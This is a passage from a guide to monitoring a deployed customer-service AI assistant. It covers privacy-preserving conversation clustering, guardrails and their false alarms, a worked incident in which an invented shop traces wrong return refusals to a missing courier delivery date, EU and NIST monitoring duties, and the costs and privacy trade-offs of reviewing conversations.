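These calculations rely on a list of input groups, and new groups appear that nobody has listed. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that finds such groups while limiting how much of anyone's conversation an employee sees. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Other software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar summaries. The language model names and describes each group, and the system discards groups that come from too few users. The model then arranges the rest into broader categories, which analysts browse without opening the conversations.

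With this method, the shop might discover that hundreds of customers are asking about a recalled toy that the help pages don't mention. If it combined the groups with its graders' results, it would also see which groups fail most often.

Clio relies on a model to follow an instruction to leave out personal details, and the model may sometimes fail to do so. In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, a stricter design that uses differential privacy. This technique adds calculated randomness so that no single conversation can noticeably change the published result.

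Both designs protect privacy by hiding small groups, which also hides rare failures. If the shop's minimum were 50 customers, a fault that exposes five addresses a month would never appear. A short summary may also record a false refund announcement as "customer received a refund", because that is how the conversation reads. The team can use grouping to decide where to look, but somebody still has to read a few traces from each troubling group.

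### Measuring failures and blocking them

A grader that runs overnight can only count failures. Preventing them requires a guardrail, a check that runs before the customer sees the answer and can withhold or replace it. A guardrail has to be fast, and its false alarms do more harm than an overnight grader's. When the grader with 95% specificity mislabels 2,370 good conversations, the team can correct its estimate of the failure rate. If the same grader blocked replies, those customers would lose a good answer.

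Unell and colleagues propose withholding an answer when their risk score is very high and adding a warning or an extra check at lower scores. They estimated the results of this approach from the 427 queries in the test period, without changing what staff saw.

| Setting | Queries flagged | Rejected answers among them (of 168) | Accepted answers among them (of 259) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 25 | 22 | 3 |
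| Intermediate | 263 | 138 | 125 |
| Most sensitive | 415 | 167 | 248 |

The strictest setting would have withheld only three answers that users liked, but it would have let through 87% of the answers they rejected. The most sensitive setting catches 99% of rejected answers, as the researchers report, but it also flags 97% of all queries. Staff would soon ignore a warning that appears nearly every time, and using it to trigger an automatic check would be almost the same as checking every query.

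A rule written in code is the best guardrail where one is possible. When the assistant writes that a refund is on its way, the software can check that the refund is confirmed before sending the message. If a customer reports a swollen lip, the shop could show emergency advice alongside the normal reply, since an unnecessary warning does little harm.

Guardrails also distort the failure count. If the shop blocks 300 false refund messages in a month, customers see a lower failure rate, although the assistant is as unreliable as before. The team should log every blocked reply and report the failure rate both before and after blocking. It should also read a sample of the blocked replies to find good answers blocked by mistake, because customers won't report answers they never received.

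### One failure from alert to regression case

In this invented example, the grader for miscounted return periods normally flags about seven conversations a day. The team has set an alert at 15, which chance alone would reach about once in 250 days. It has similar alerts for ten failure types in all, so it expects a false alarm every three or four weeks. On a Tuesday in mid-January, the alert for miscounted return periods goes off at four in the afternoon.

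The head of support reads the 15 conversations and finds that the assistant has refused 13 valid returns. A developer considers a rollback but sees that the team has released nothing for two weeks, so the previous version would probably do the same. All 13 parcels came from a courier that the shop began using on 9 December. This courier's records leave the delivery date blank, so the assistant has been counting from dispatch instead. Nobody could have noticed in December, because the assistant could wrongly refuse a return only once 30 days had passed since dispatch.

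At five o'clock the team has support staff take over every customer who seems too late, and leaves the assistant running for everyone else. This gives the staff about 40 extra conversations a day, but it prevents any more wrong refusals while the developers look for a proper fix.

The next morning the team searches the order records for customers the assistant has already turned away. The grader's flags alone aren't enough, because the grader misses some failures. The assistant had refused returns from 61 people whose orders came by the new courier, and 44 of them were within 30 days of delivery. The head of support writes to all 44 and accepts their returns.

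To fix the error, the shop's software now fetches the delivery date from the courier's tracking service, calculates the last day for a return and gives that date to the model, so the model no longer has to count the days. If the tracking service has no date, the conversation goes to a colleague. The team runs each of the 13 saved conversations five times and gets no wrong refusals. It also checks that ten customers who really were late still get a refusal. It then releases the fix to 5% of customers, expands the release over a week, and removes the temporary rule.

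The test set already included a customer whose parcel was dispatched too long ago to qualify for a return but delivered within the limit. That case had always passed because she had pasted in an email with both dates. The team adds three new cases to the regression set. In the first, the order record has no delivery date, the parcel left 34 days ago and the tracking service shows that it arrived 27 days ago, so the assistant must accept the return. In the second, it arrived 31 days ago, so the assistant must refuse. In the third, there is no delivery date anywhere, so the assistant must pass the customer on. All three use made-up names and order numbers, and a fixed date for "today". The team also sets an alert for blank delivery dates, which would have exposed the fault a month earlier.

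### What official bodies expect

In the United States, NIST has described the monitoring of deployed AI systems but has not yet set a standard for it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides consistent service, how well it serves the people who use it, security, compliance with the law, and large-scale effects on society. The returns team's counts belong mostly to the first category. The report calls best practices and validated methods "nascent" and leaves open how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones.

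The EU AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 72* requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan included in the technical documentation. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it too and, where relevant, to inform the provider.

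The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and some biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Article 72 was not postponed, and the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. But the article's duty concerns compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

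Providers will also get less detailed instructions than lawmakers first planned. The original text of the EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* required the European Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish guidance that includes a template. A returns assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, so the shop's reasons for monitoring are practical.

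### Cost, privacy and using customers as testers

Husain and Shankar report in *AI Evals* that they spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, and they advise teams to expect to spend most of their effort understanding failures rather than building automated checks. For the shop, reading 400 conversations a month at three minutes each takes 20 hours. The reader costs £500 a month at £25 an hour, and the grader costs £250 at half a penny per conversation, for a total of £750. If an average failure costs the shop £5 in staff time and lost goods, monitoring pays for itself by preventing 150 failures a month, about 6% of the 2,400 that occur. A shop with 500 conversations a month has only about 24 failures to prevent, too few to justify the same programme. It could have someone read 50 conversations a month and use code checks for anything that involves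 money.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, since customers write about illness and bereavement without expecting a stranger to read it. The shop can tell them clearly that staff review some conversations, and it can remove names before anyone reads them, limit who has access, and delete old traces. At 400 readings a month, staff see fewer than 1% of conversations. Privacy law still applies when monitoring is a legal duty. The amended European Union rules state that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. Customers still lose some privacy, and the shop has to weigh that against the wrong answers customers would keep receiving without review.

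Any new version will surprise its first users, and a staged release reduces their number. If the new version has a serious fault that takes a week to find, about 580 conversations are at risk at 5% of traffic, compared with about 11,700 if everyone gets it at once. This answers the criticism that a staged release uses customers as unpaid testers who never agreed to take part, but only if the team has already done the testing it can do without customers and can put the harm right afterwards. The shop can refund a customer who was wrongly refused, but a charity that offers a chatbot to people with eating disorders can't undo the effect of dangerous dieting advice. The charity's first users should therefore be informed volunteers, with a clinician reading every answer before it is sent.
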